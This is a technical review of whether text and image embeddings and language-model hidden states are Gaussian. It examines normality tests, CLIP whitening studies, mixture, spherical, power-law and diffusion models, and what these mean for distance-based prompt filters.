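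$$HZ=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k}e^{-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}|z_j-z_k|^2}-\frac{2(1+\gamma^2)^{-d/2}}{n}\sum_{j}e^{-\frac{\gamma^2|z_j|^2}{2(1+\gamma^2)}}+(1+2\gamma^2)^{-d/2}$$

where γ is a constant that depends on n and d. The studies that recommend the test mostly concern a handful of dimensions.

In high dimensions the statistic hardly depends on the data. For 5,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, γ² is about 0.52, and two whitened vectors typically have a squared distance of about 1,536. Each pair of different vectors contributes about e⁻³⁹⁹, or 10⁻¹⁷³, to the first sum. The second and third terms are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nearly all of the statistic comes from the 5,000 terms that compare a vector with itself, which add up to exactly 1/n. Unless the sample has near-duplicates, the statistic is 1/5,000 to more than 50 decimal places, whether or not the vectors are Gaussian.

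When a test's statistic is nearly constant, the test can reject Gaussian data or miss non-Gaussian data, depending on how the software computes the cut-off. In *A One-Sample Test for Normality with Kernel Methods* (2015), the Henze–Zirkler test rejected samples from exact Gaussians almost every time in 100 dimensions. In *New normality test in high dimension with kernel methods* (2014), its false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, but it lost power as the dimension grew. At the size of a prompt embedding, the result of this test is therefore not evidence for or against a Gaussian.

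Some newer tests handle high dimensions better. *High-Dimensional Invariant Tests of Multivariate Normality Based on Radial Concentration* (2025) discusses one whose guarantee requires d to be far below √n, which for d = 4096 means far more than 17 million prompts. The paper also proposes its own test, based on how tightly the radius concentrates. Its false alarm rate stayed near 5% in every simulated setting. The test was also sensitive to the multivariate t distribution, even when the individual coordinates looked almost normal. That distribution is a scale mixture, the kind of departure from normality that matters most for embeddings.

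### Clouds of questions and paraphrases

Two studies of sentence embeddings report results in favour of a Gaussian. In *QAEncoder*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) try to improve document search by using a language model to generate questions that a document could answer, then representing the document partly by the average embedding of those questions. Some of their theory assumes that the embeddings of one document's questions follow a Gaussian. They first tried the Henze–Zirkler test, but found that it wrongly rejected samples drawn from a true 768-dimensional Gaussian. They switched to a chi-square plot and an Anderson–Darling test of each coordinate. The points on the plot lay close to the diagonal, and no coordinate failed the Anderson–Darling test.

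Neither result is strong evidence. The description of the tests omits the number of questions, which determines how far the distances can depart from the diagonal and how much power the coordinate test has. The perfect pass rate is also a little odd, because about 38 of 768 exactly normal coordinates should fail at the 5% level. The paper's theorem also assumes that the question embeddings and their mean all have length 1, which is possible only if the embeddings are identical.

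*Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the spread of a cloud of sentence embeddings to detect uncertainty. To test whether a query is ambiguous, the method has a language model write 20 variants of it, whose embeddings should be further apart if the query is ambiguous than if it is clear. To detect a possible hallucination, it samples 20 responses to the same question instead. It measures spread as log det(VᵀV), the logarithm of a squared volume, where the columns of V are the embeddings, scaled to unit length and projected onto a few principal components. If the cloud is Gaussian, this volume is closely related to the entropy of the distribution.

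To check the Gaussian assumption, they made a chi-square plot for each cloud and computed the R² between the observed and theoretical quantiles. The R² exceeded 0.8 for 90.5% of the query sets in CLAMBER, a collection of clear and ambiguous questions, and for 71.4% of the response sets in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They call this strong support for the assumption.

The size of the clouds weakens that conclusion. In the main experiments, each query has 20 variants in 10 dimensions. For exactly Gaussian data of this size, the squared distances have a variance of 8.6, while the chi-square law predicts 20. Li, Yu and colleagues describe R² both as alignment with the diagonal and as the fit of a regression line. Even the ideal quantiles of Gaussian data would score only about 0.7 against the diagonal, which is below their threshold, but about 0.96 against a fitted line. The high scores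 suggest that they used a fitted line, in which case R² is high for almost any distribution, as it is with other quantile plots.

The problem is worse for the response sets, because the main experiment uses 20 responses in 20 dimensions, one too few to invert the covariance matrix. If the test used the same settings, it needed a workaround to compute distances. A pseudo-inverse, which ignores the direction with no variance, would give every response a squared distance of exactly 19, whatever the data.

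Even a perfect result would apply only to the variants of one text. The distribution over all prompts also depends on where each text's cloud of variants lies and how the clouds differ in size. If every cloud were Gaussian with the same covariance, and the centres were Gaussian too, the whole population would be Gaussian. But *Semantic Volume* works only because ambiguous queries have wider clouds than clear ones. If clouds have the same shape but different sizes, the variants' deviations from their own centres follow a scale mixture rather than a single Gaussian, even when each cloud is exactly Gaussian. The method's success is therefore mild evidence against a single Gaussian for all prompts.

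### Whitened embeddings against their clones

The strongest joint test so far clearly rejects a Gaussian distribution. Ahnouch and Elaachak split the CLIP embeddings of their 5,000 captioned photographs in half, whitened one half with the mean and covariance of the other, and repeated this for five splits. They did the same with two artificial datasets, a Gaussian clone with the mean and covariance of the real data and a spherical clone that also matches the real distribution of whitened radii but has uniform whitened directions. Comparing the real data with the spherical clone shows whether the radii alone account for the departure from a Gaussian.

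| Measure | Images | Gaussian clone | Spherical clone | Captions | Gaussian clone | Spherical clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the radius | 5.99 | 1.02 | 4.78 | 8.09 | 1.01 | 6.39 |
| Excess kurtosis, principal axes | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Excess kurtosis, encoder's own axes | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of radius with alignment to the leading axis | −0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.27 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

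The radius varies about six times as much as the Gaussian clone's for images and eight times as much for captions. Errors in the covariance estimate cannot explain the difference, because the clones have the same errors.

The other rows rule out a simple scale mixture. The difference in kurtosis between axes was already evidence against one, and neither clone shows that difference. The radius also tends to be smaller for vectors that point along the leading principal axis, whereas in a spherical distribution it cannot depend on direction.

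Splitting the data was essential for this last result. In-sample whitening forces the average of (z·v)² to equal 1 for every direction v, which hides most of the dependence between length and direction. With in-sample whitening, the correlations of −0.45 and −0.27 changed to between 0.02 and 0.06.

The same pattern appeared in all six image encoders that Ahnouch and Elaachak tested, with radii that varied 5.9 to 7.6 times as much as a Gaussian clone's. Four were versions of CLIP. The fifth, SigLIP, also learns from images and text but uses a different loss, and the sixth, DINOv2, learns from images alone without a contrastive loss of this kind. The departure from a Gaussian is therefore not specific to InfoNCE, which does not constrain the lengths of embeddings.

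*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also supports the finding about directions. It rescales the principal components of CLIP embeddings to equal variance and compares the embeddings with copies in which each vector is rotated independently at random. Rotation preserves each vector's length, so it leaves any spherical distribution unchanged, including a scale mixture. Embeddings of ImageNet photographs differed clearly from their rotated copies in kurtosis and in a measure of how far the vectors line up with a few axes. Embeddings of white-noise images did not, with p-values of 0.62 and 0.81. The structure therefore seems to come from the content of the photographs as well as from the encoder.

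### A scale shared by many small directions

Ahnouch and Elaachak attribute the wide spread of radii to whitening, which gives directions with little variance the same weight as the rest. In CLIP's image embeddings, the leading 95 principal directions carry 66% of the squared length before whitening. After whitening, every direction has variance 1, so these 95 carry 95/768 of the squared length, or 12%. The radius therefore depends mostly on the other 673 directions, which had little influence on the original vector.

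They model an embedding as

$$z=A\,c(x)+\sigma(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where A c(x) is the part in the leading directions, ε is random noise in the rest, and σ(x) is a size that depends on the input x. An input with a large σ(x) has large values in all the low-variance directions at once. Each coordinate changes only slightly, but the effects add up in the radius.

The size of this effect is easy to derive. Let T be the squared length of the whitened vector in m low-variance directions, and let s be the input's variance factor, with mean 1 and variance V. For a given s, T is s times a chi-square variable with m degrees of freedom, so it has mean sm and variance 2s²m. Averaging over inputs gives

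$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=m^2V+2m(1+V)$$

Suppose each embedding is a standard Gaussian vector in m directions, multiplied by an independent random scale whose square has mean 1 and variance V. The variance of its squared length is then 1 + V(1 + m/2) times the Gaussian value of 2m. This ratio grows with the number of directions, while the excess kurtosis of each coordinate stays at 3V.

Suppose the factor in the earlier example, with V = 0.05, affects all 4,096 directions. The ratio is then about 103, so the standard deviation of the squared radius is about ten times the Gaussian value. The standard deviation of the radius itself is about 7.2 instead of 0.7. The Anderson–Darling test needs roughly 9,600 samples to detect the departure from a Gaussian in a single coordinate, but the radii of a dozen prompts would be enough if the mean and covariance were known.

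To test the explanation on real data, Ahnouch and Elaachak split the low-variance directions in half and compared the squared lengths in the two halves. A shared factor should make the two squared lengths rise and fall together. Their correlation was 0.76 for CLIP images and 0.85 for captions, compared with −0.08 for a Gaussian clone. It was 0.91 for DINOv2 but 0.41 for a smaller CLIP model.

A single factor is too simple, though. If V comes from the spread of the radius alone, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.95 for both CLIP image models. Ahnouch and Elaachak therefore give each half its own factor and choose V and the correlation between the factors to match both measurements. The agreement between the halves is part of the fit in this version, although they describe it in the abstract as a prediction with no free parameters. The kurtosis of the coordinates is a more independent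 check. For CLIP images, the fitted V of 0.137 implies an excess kurtosis of 0.41, and the measured value is 0.49. The match is much poorer for the smaller CLIP model, where the implied value is 0.94 and the measured value is 1.37.

The factor seems to measure how unusual an input is. Within each encoder, the whitened radius had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.93 with the average distance to an image's 20 nearest neighbours, which can be calculated without assuming a Gaussian distribution. Different encoders also ranked the images similarly, with an average correlation of 0.62. The radius was almost unrelated to the complexity of an image's pixels.

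The spread of radii also depends on the dataset. Across 22 sets of embeddings, from two encoders and six image collections, the spread tended to be larger when the embeddings had fewer effective dimensions, because that leaves more low-variance directions for the factor to affect. By the same logic, the embeddings used to fit a filter could depart further from a Gaussian if they come from one narrow kind of prompt than if they come from varied traffic. Ahnouch and Elaachak tested the relationship only on images.

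### Thresholds fail, but rankings mostly survive

A filter that flags a fixed percentage of inputs needs the correct distribution of the radius. With 768 dimensions, the chi distribution puts 1% of vectors beyond a radius of about 29.4. But CLIP image embeddings have an average radius of 27.4 with a standard deviation of 3.9, so this cut-off is only about half a standard deviation above the average and flags 31% of images instead of 1%. The table compares the intended rates with the actual ones.

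| Intended rate | Images, Gaussian cut-off | Captions, Gaussian cut-off | Images, recalibrated | Captions, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 35.8% | 36.5% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 31.2% | 33.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Stricter cut-offs hardly help, because cut-offs calculated from the Gaussian model are too close together. Lowering the intended rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the cut-off by only about 0.5.

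The repair does not require a model of all 768 dimensions. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimate the density p of the radius r from the data, which is a one-dimensional problem, and replace the Gaussian score with

$$-\log p(r)+(d-1)\log r$$

The second term accounts for how a shell's volume grows with its radius. For a spherical distribution, this score equals the negative log density up to a constant. Someone who needs only a cut-off for a filter can set it directly from the observed distances of ordinary inputs, as Min and colleagues did with 200 clean examples.

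Recalibration corrects the average flagging rate, but the rate can still differ between kinds of input because the radius depends on direction. A 1% cut-off flagged 3.65% of the images that pointed away from the leading principal axis and none of those aligned with it. A prompt filter with the same problem would flag harmless prompts on some topics several times as often as on others.

Rankings are more robust. If the distribution were spherical, ranking by radius would be the same as ranking by density under a mild condition on p(r), which the measured radii satisfy by a factor of 37. The real embeddings are not spherical, so Ahnouch and Elaachak let the distribution of the radius depend on one direction and ranked the inputs again. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.84 for images and 0.95 for captions. The extreme end changed more, with 60% of the images and 78% of the captions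 in the top 1% remaining there.

The distance can also separate ordinary inputs from unfamiliar ones. When it was fitted to DINOv2 embeddings of everyday photographs and tested on random pairs of one such photograph and one image from another dataset, the image from the other dataset had the larger distance 97.4% of the time. The low-variance directions alone scored 97.3%, while the leading directions scored 16.7%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But a good ranking does not guarantee a good filter at a low false-alarm rate, since a cut-off that flagged 1% of the everyday photographs caught only 61% of the other images.

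### Ellipsoids and log-concave distributions

In an earlier study, *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) examined CLIP's embeddings of MS-COCO images and captions before scaling to unit length. Image and caption embeddings form separate shells, and two coordinates are enough to tell them apart with 100% accuracy. A single Gaussian would therefore fit the combined embeddings badly. Each shell is an ellipsoid because the variances differ between coordinates, and it is tilted because the coordinates are correlated. Its centre is about one typical shell radius from the origin.

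The properties of a single shell are all consistent with a Gaussian. The shells are fairly thin. After Levi and Gilboa subtracted the mean, the image vectors had an average length of 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

Levi and Gilboa cite theorems about log-concave distributions with identity covariance as background for the thin shells. CLIP's embeddings have identity covariance only after whitening. A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, as with a Gaussian, a Laplace distribution, or a uniform distribution on a convex shape. Its tails can be heavier than a Gaussian's, but they must fall off at least exponentially.

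Whitened CLIP embeddings are probably not log-concave, so replacing the Gaussian with another log-concave distribution is unlikely to be enough. *Thin-shell bounds via parallel coupling* (2025) proves that for any log-concave vector with identity covariance, the standard deviation of the radius stays below a fixed constant in any dimension. The general constant may be large, but independent Laplace coordinates give only about 1.1, and no spherical log-concave distribution in high dimensions can exceed about 1. The whitened CLIP radii have standard deviations of about 4 to 5, even with in-sample whitening. A shared scale factor also makes the standard deviation grow with √d, which cannot happen in a log-concave family.

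### Hidden states of language models

Most of this evidence comes from CLIP and similar encoders. CLIP captions are the closest to prompts, but they are short descriptions of photographs, and CLIP's text encoder is trained for a different objective than a chat model. The most closely related work on the hidden states of chat models does not test the joint distribution.

*RDQ* (2026), a paper on quantisation, applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, to the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. The test rejected normality in 27 of the 32 layers, and the distribution in layer 23 had two peaks. (The text lists six layers that passed, which would make 33 in total.) The paper concludes that Gaussian analysis is invalid for most of the model. But the test examines a one-dimensional distribution for each layer. If that distribution pools the coordinates,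 even a jointly Gaussian vector could fail the test.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) comes closer, because it measures the length of the whole vector. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it reports that the spread of lengths is 2.3 times a reference value, apparently that of an isotropic Gaussian. It treats this as a thin shell and attributes it to normalisation layers. However, the lengths are raw, and a large constant coordinate can make them look stable whatever the other coordinates do. If a coordinate fixed at about 300 is added to the example with V = 0.05, the raw length has a standard deviation of only 0.5% of its mean, less than the 1.1% of a standard Gaussian, although the whitened radius still varies ten times as much as a Gaussian's.

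*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) scores outputs for policy violations by the squared length of their whitened hidden states. Its proof that this equals the squared Mahalanobis distance holds for any distribution, so it does not test whether the hidden states are Gaussian. One version of the method keeps only the leading principal directions. Those directions carried little or none of the useful signal in Ahnouch and Elaachak's image tests, so this choice could matter a great deal if hidden states behave the same way.

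A clone test would be straightforward to run on hidden states. For the last-token states of Llama-3-8B, it would require more than 4,096 prompts, preferably several times as many, to estimate the covariance, and a second set to measure the radii. The result could differ from CLIP's in either direction. Next-token training, unlike CLIP's training, does not spread prompts over a sphere, and nobody has measured how strongly the low-variance directions of hidden states share a common scale.

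## Mixtures, spheres and other models fitted to real embeddings

Whitened CLIP embeddings clearly do not follow a single Gaussian, and hidden states may not either. Researchers have fitted other models to language-model vectors, including mixtures of Gaussians, distributions on a sphere, power-law distributions and densities learned by neural networks. Most of them wanted to steer a language model or detect its errors, and they judged the fitted distribution by how well this worked. A distribution can do well on such tests without describing the vectors better than a Gaussian does.

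### Thousands of small Gaussians

In 4,096 dimensions, each component of a Gaussian mixture needs about 8.4 million parameters for a full covariance matrix, which is impractical with thousands of components. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a cheaper version called a mixture of factor analysers. Its density is

$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(x\mid \mu_k,\;W_kW_k^\top+\Psi\right)$$

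Each vector drawn from this model comes from a component k, chosen with probability πₖ. The vector is the component's centre μₖ plus a random combination of the columns of Wₖ, with standard normal coefficients, plus independent noise in every coordinate. The columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which the component's vectors vary, and the diagonal matrix Ψ holds the noise variances. If Wₖ has ten columns, a component has about 45,000 parameters.

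Shafran and colleagues placed the centres by running K-means, a clustering algorithm, on four million token vectors. They then used gradient descent to maximise the likelihood of 100 million token vectors from The Pile, a large text collection. They fitted mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The largest mixture for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters, roughly 170 times as many as a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

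Some components are narrow and cover a single token, such as "National", in different contexts. Others are broad and cover a theme such as films. In Gemma, larger mixtures had mostly narrow components, while in Llama most components stayed broad even in a mixture of 32,000. Narrow components matter less for prompt embeddings than for token vectors. If a chat template gives every prompt the same last token, differences between tokens cannot split the last-token states into clusters, so a mixture that fits token vectors well may have less of an advantage on prompts.

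The components are not natural clusters. Shafran and colleagues asked a language model whether each of 670 components shared a theme with its three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared one with at least one neighbour. Happiness and surprise, for example, have separate components within a larger region for emotions. A mixture with enough components can approximate almost any smooth density, including a single curved cloud, so the number of components does not show how many groups the vectors form.

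All components of this mixture share the same noise matrix Ψ, which also limits how well the mixture can model the radius. Outside its own ten directions, each component has the same spread as every other. In CLIP, unusual inputs had large values in all the low-variance directions at once. A mixture with shared noise can hardly represent that pattern, even with thousands of components. If hidden states behave the same way, giving each component its own noise level could improve the fit more than adding components would.

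### How the mixture performed

One test measured how well the mixture reconstructs vectors it was not fitted to, using the component's centre plus the best combination of its ten directions. K-means, which uses only the nearest centre, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error. The ten directions therefore remove roughly a quarter to a third of the error left after choosing a centre, so most of the variation within a region lies outside them.

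Shafran and colleagues also compared the mixtures with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In their table, the mixture had lower reconstruction error in four of the twelve cases, although they write that the autoencoders had lower error in every setting. Reconstruction error is a poor measure of how well a model fits the density, because a model can reconstruct vectors well while assigning the wrong probabilities to them.

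The study compared the mixture with a single factor analyser on a localisation benchmark, which tests whether a method can find the part of a hidden state that carries a given piece of information. Researchers replace that part with the corresponding part from another input and check whether the model's answer changes as expected. On RAVEL, which covers the country, continent and language associated with an entity, the single factor analyser matched the mixture. On a multiple-choice task, where the information is the position of the right answer, the mixture scored 80.2% for Gemma and 70.5% for Llama, while the single factor analyser scored about 35% for both.

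The second result favours the mixture but does not show that the hidden states form clusters. The single factor analyser had 25 or 50 directions, as many as each component of the mixture, but the mixture had 100 or 250 components. The mixture may have done better simply because it had far more directions in total. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would have been a stronger baseline.

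The RAVEL results are also hard to interpret as evidence about shape. For Gemma, the centres alone scored as well as the full mixture, which suggests that the relevant information is which region a vector belongs to. But the single factor analyser, which has no regions, scored equally well. Both descriptions apparently provide the same information, so we cannot use the score to decide which one fits the distribution.

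Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving hidden states towards a component's centre. In Gemma, the median score for this method was roughly twice that of steering with sparse autoencoders, though a plain instruction in the prompt worked better than both. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) later compared ten ways of representing concepts with many members, such as animals or countries, including the mixture. For each concept, they selected the single component most associated with it, drew points from the flat subspace around that component's centre, and moved the model's hidden states towards those points.

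Appapogu and colleagues found that subspaces with an offset from the origin steered more reliably than single directions or subspaces through the origin, though no method consistently beat prompting. Most of the advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions. This fits the RAVEL result, which also suggests that a region's location carries much of the useful information. But they drew points from the subspaces with a spread tuned for steering, so the benchmark measures whether a region produces the right words, not how probable its vectors are.

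### A mixture that barely helped

An older experiment by Li and colleagues compared mixtures with a single Gaussian more directly. Accuracy on BLiMP was 83.0% with one Gaussian, 84.1% with two components, 83.6% with four, 84.9% with eight and 82.7% with sixteen. Changing the training text had a larger effect, with accuracy ranging from 79.5% for transcribed speech to 84.0% for fiction.

The small improvement does not show that a single Gaussian fits almost as well as a mixture, partly because there was too little data to fit the mixture well. The training set had 1,000 sentences of about 15 tokens each, so each of the sixteen components had only about 940 vectors on average. Each component also had a full covariance matrix in 768 dimensions, and 940 vectors are barely enough to make such a matrix invertible. Even if the vectors came from sixteen Gaussians, the estimates would have been very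 poor.

The test also depends only on which of two similar sentences gets the higher score. Suppose that the vectors form two equal clusters, centred at +10 and −10 along one direction, and that they are standard normal around their centre in every direction. A single Gaussian has variance 101 along that direction, so it spreads probability over the empty space between the clusters. The mixture's average log-likelihood is higher by

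$$\tfrac12\log 101-\log 2\approx1.6$$

per vector. But if an ungrammatical word changes the vector only in the other directions, both models give exactly the same difference between the two sentences. The mixture fits much better, yet its accuracy on the test is no higher.

A vector halfway between the clusters has the highest possible density under the single Gaussian, but under the mixture its density is about e⁻⁵⁰ times that at a cluster's centre (ignoring a factor of two). A filter might receive such vectors if an attacker combines two kinds of prompt, but BLiMP's minimal pairs are unlikely to produce many of them.

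### Directions on a sphere

Another approach ignores the length of the vector and models only its direction. The von Mises–Fisher distribution is the simplest bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, with density

$$p(u)=C_d(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\mu\cdot u)$$

where u and μ are unit vectors and C_d(κ) makes the total probability 1. The density is highest at μ, and a larger κ concentrates the vectors more tightly around it. This is also the distribution of a Gaussian vector with equal variance in every direction, once we condition on its length being 1. The model therefore has no covariance matrix and cannot represent a cloud that is wider in some directions than in others.

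Park, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, used one such distribution for truthful answers and another for false ones. They took the hidden state of the last token at the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, where the text is a question followed by the model's answer. The probability that an answer belongs to class c is then

$$p(c\mid u)=\frac{\exp(\kappa\,\mu_c\cdot u)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\kappa\,\mu_{c'}\cdot u)}$$

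They justified the sphere by plotting the lengths of the hidden states, which were close to 140 for Llama and between about 300 and 330 for Qwen. The plots do not favour a sphere over a Gaussian, because vectors drawn from a high-dimensional Gaussian with equal variances also vary little in length, and the final normalisation layer would keep the lengths similar anyway.

The value of κ is also far too small for this to be a realistic density. Park, Du and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 and chose 10 because it worked well for detection. Under the von Mises–Fisher distribution, the cosine t between a vector and μ has density proportional to

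$$(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,e^{\kappa t}$$

which peaks where κ = (d − 3)t/(1 − t²). In 4,096 dimensions, κ = 10 puts the peak at a cosine of 0.0024, while the cosines of completely random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016. The fitted distribution is therefore almost uniform. If the vectors in a class typically had a cosine of 0.5 with its centre, κ would need to be about 2,700.

The classifier works because it uses only the difference between two cosines, and κ controls how sharply that difference affects the probability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, it had an 84.2% chance of ranking a truthful answer above a false one with 32 labelled examples, compared with 85.5% for a version trained on full labels. Park, Du and colleagues had also trained a vector and added it to an earlier layer to separate the two classes. The resulting clusters partly reflect that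 training, so they give little evidence about the natural distribution of hidden states.

### Power-law tails

The strict sense of "heavy-tailed" comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. A positive variable X is regularly varying with index α if, for every fixed x > 0,

$$\frac{P(X>tx)}{P(X>t)}\to x^{-\alpha}\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

With α = 1, doubling a large threshold halves the chance of exceeding it. For a normal variable, doubling the threshold from four to eight standard deviations divides the chance by about 50 billion. The definition for vectors also requires the distribution of the extreme vectors' directions to stabilize as the threshold rises.

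Jalalzai, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Heavy-tailed Representations, Text Polarity Classification & Data Augmentation*, tested BERT's embeddings and found that they do not meet the conditions for power-law tails. This is evidence against power-law tails but not for a Gaussian, since a Laplace distribution would also fail the test. BERT normalises its output, which puts an upper limit on every coordinate, and a bounded variable cannot have a power-law tail. The embeddings therefore had to depart from a power law far enough into the tail, although a finite sample could still have resembled one over part of its range.

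Their goal was to use a theorem about classification that applies only to power-law vectors. Among the largest of such vectors, the best classifier needs only the direction, so multiplying a vector by 2 should not change its label. To make the theorem applicable, they trained a network to map each BERT embedding to a new vector with the required tails. The training loss combined three parts:

- the classification error on the largest 25% of the new vectors;
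- the classification error on the rest;
- the distance between the distribution of the new vectors and a chosen power-law distribution.

A second network estimated the distance by trying to tell the new vectors from samples of the target.

On two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment, a classifier trained on the new vectors beat the same classifier trained on BERT's original vectors. Jalalzai and colleagues also generated new training sentences by enlarging a vector and turning it back into text, which mostly preserved the sentiment. As with SIGReg's Gaussian target, these results show that imposing a particular shape can be useful, but not that the original embeddings had that shape.

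Inputs with extreme vectors, both in BERT and in the new representation, tended to be longer and harder for the models to handle. A prompt filter that flags large vectors could therefore flag many long but harmless texts.

Fitting a distribution to a model's outputs is different from fitting one to its hidden states. For example, someone might fit a Student t distribution, which has power-law tails, to the logits (the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens). For a single prompt, this fit describes how the scores vary across the vocabulary, not how hidden states vary across prompts.

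### A density learned by a diffusion model

A neural network can learn a distribution without assuming a formula for it. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this by training a diffusion model, a type best known for generating images, on one billion token vectors. The vectors came from the middle layer of Llama models with one and eight billion parameters, run on web text. The researchers excluded the marker at the start of each text, where massive activations often occur.

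Training mixes a real vector z₀, after standardising its coordinates, with Gaussian noise ε:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\varepsilon$$

The network takes the mixture and the value of t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the real vector to the noise. Generating a new vector starts from pure noise at t = 1 and takes many small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t = 0. The network processes each token vector separately, so it models single hidden states rather than whole sequences.

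Luo and colleagues checked the result by measuring the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated vectors and 50,000 real ones, each from a different document. A lower distance means a closer match. The table gives the results alongside those of sparse autoencoders, which had the easier task of reconstructing real vectors.

| Source of the vectors | Parameters in the added model | Fréchet distance, one-billion-parameter Llama | Fréchet distance, eight-billion-parameter Llama |
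|---|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real vectors | none | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.1 billion / 1.0 billion | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Smallest diffusion model | 0.5 billion / 3.4 billion | 0.68 | 5.93 |
| Largest diffusion model | 3.3 billion | 0.53 | not applicable |

The diffusion model beats the autoencoder at both sizes, and its results improve with scale. Based on these results and plots of the first two principal components, Luo and colleagues describe its samples as nearly indistinguishable from real vectors.

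### Why a Gaussian would win on Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance cannot support that conclusion, because it depends only on the means and covariances. As Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, explain, it is the squared distance between two Gaussians fitted to the two samples:

$$\mathrm{FD}=|\mu_g-\mu_r|^2+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_g+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_r-2\operatorname{tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g^{1/2}\,\Sigma_r\,\Sigma_g^{1/2}}$$

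where r stands for real and g for generated. Any distribution with the right mean and covariance therefore has a distance of zero, apart from sampling error. The distribution described earlier, with 8,192 points on the coordinate axes, is at distance zero from a standard Gaussian.

The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, and a single Gaussian fitted to the real activations would match both almost perfectly. Its samples should score close to 0.22 on the smaller Llama, better than the 0.53 of a diffusion model with 3.3 billion parameters. The diffusion model could still be the better model, because it may capture a lot of structure that the distance doesn't measure. A low Fréchet distance is therefore no evidence that a learned density fits better than a Gaussian.

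The measure also gives little weight to directions with small variance. If two distributions have the same mean and principal directions, each direction contributes the squared difference between the two standard deviations along it. A 1% error in a standard deviation of 100 adds 1 to the distance, while omitting a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.01. Yet both directions count equally after whitening, and in CLIP the low-variance ones dominated the radius. A generator could therefore have a low Fréchet distance even if its vectors had unrealistic Mahalanobis distances.

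Lee and Kim found a similar concentration when they broke down the Fréchet distance for images by direction. Between Stable Diffusion 1.5 images and a reference set of photographs, one direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24% of the distance, and three accounted for 30%. More sampling steps improved a separate measure of image quality but increased the Fréchet distance, and two-thirds of the increase came from the leading direction. Hidden states with outlier dimensions could show the same effect, but the experiments covered only images, videos and proteins.

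### Better evidence from denoising

Luo and colleagues also used a test that depends on more than the covariance. They mixed each hidden state equally with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps, and put the result back into Llama. A good model of the distribution should restore the details that Llama needs to predict the next token. The language-model loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when a sparse autoencoder reconstructed the states. In the chat version of the same Llama, which neither method was trained on, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222.

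These results show that the diffusion model captures structure that Llama uses, but the comparison is with an autoencoder, which has to compress each state into a few active directions. A fitted Gaussian can also remove noise. Under the Gaussian, the best estimate of the original vector is a linear function of the noisy one. This linear filter pulls the low-variance directions strongly towards the mean and leaves the high-variance ones nearly unchanged. Running it through the same test would show how much the diffusion model gains from modelling structure beyond the covariance.

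The training loss allows an even simpler comparison. Along a principal direction with variance λ, the best linear prediction of ε − z₀ has an average squared error of λ/((1 − t)²λ + t²). Averaging over t between 0 and 1 gives (π/2)√λ, so the total loss per coordinate is

$$L_{\text{Gaussian}}=\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

if training draws t uniformly. For exactly Gaussian vectors, no network can do better than this. For other vectors with the same covariance, the linear prediction has the same loss, but a network can improve on it by using the non-Gaussian structure. The gap between the network's loss and this formula therefore shows how far the vectors depart from a Gaussian, and calculating it requires only the eigenvalues of the covariance.

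The diffusion losses are hard to interpret without those eigenvalues. Luo and colleagues fitted the curve 0.52 + 435.1·C^(−0.169) to the loss, where C is the training compute, so the estimated floor is 0.52. Hidden states have strongly correlated coordinates, and an exact Gaussian with all its variance spread evenly over 11% of the directions would also have a loss of 0.52. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, the Gaussian loss would instead be 1.57, and a loss near 0.52 would be overwhelming evidence against a Gaussian.

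### What a fair comparison needs

Accuracy, reconstruction error and Fréchet distance do not rank these models by how well they fit. The natural measure for that is held-out likelihood, which is the average of log p(x) over vectors that played no part in the fitting. If q is the true distribution, then for any two models

$$\mathbb E_q[\log p_1(x)]-\mathbb E_q[\log p_2(x)]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_2)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_1)$$

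so the model with the higher average is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This holds even though nobody knows q.

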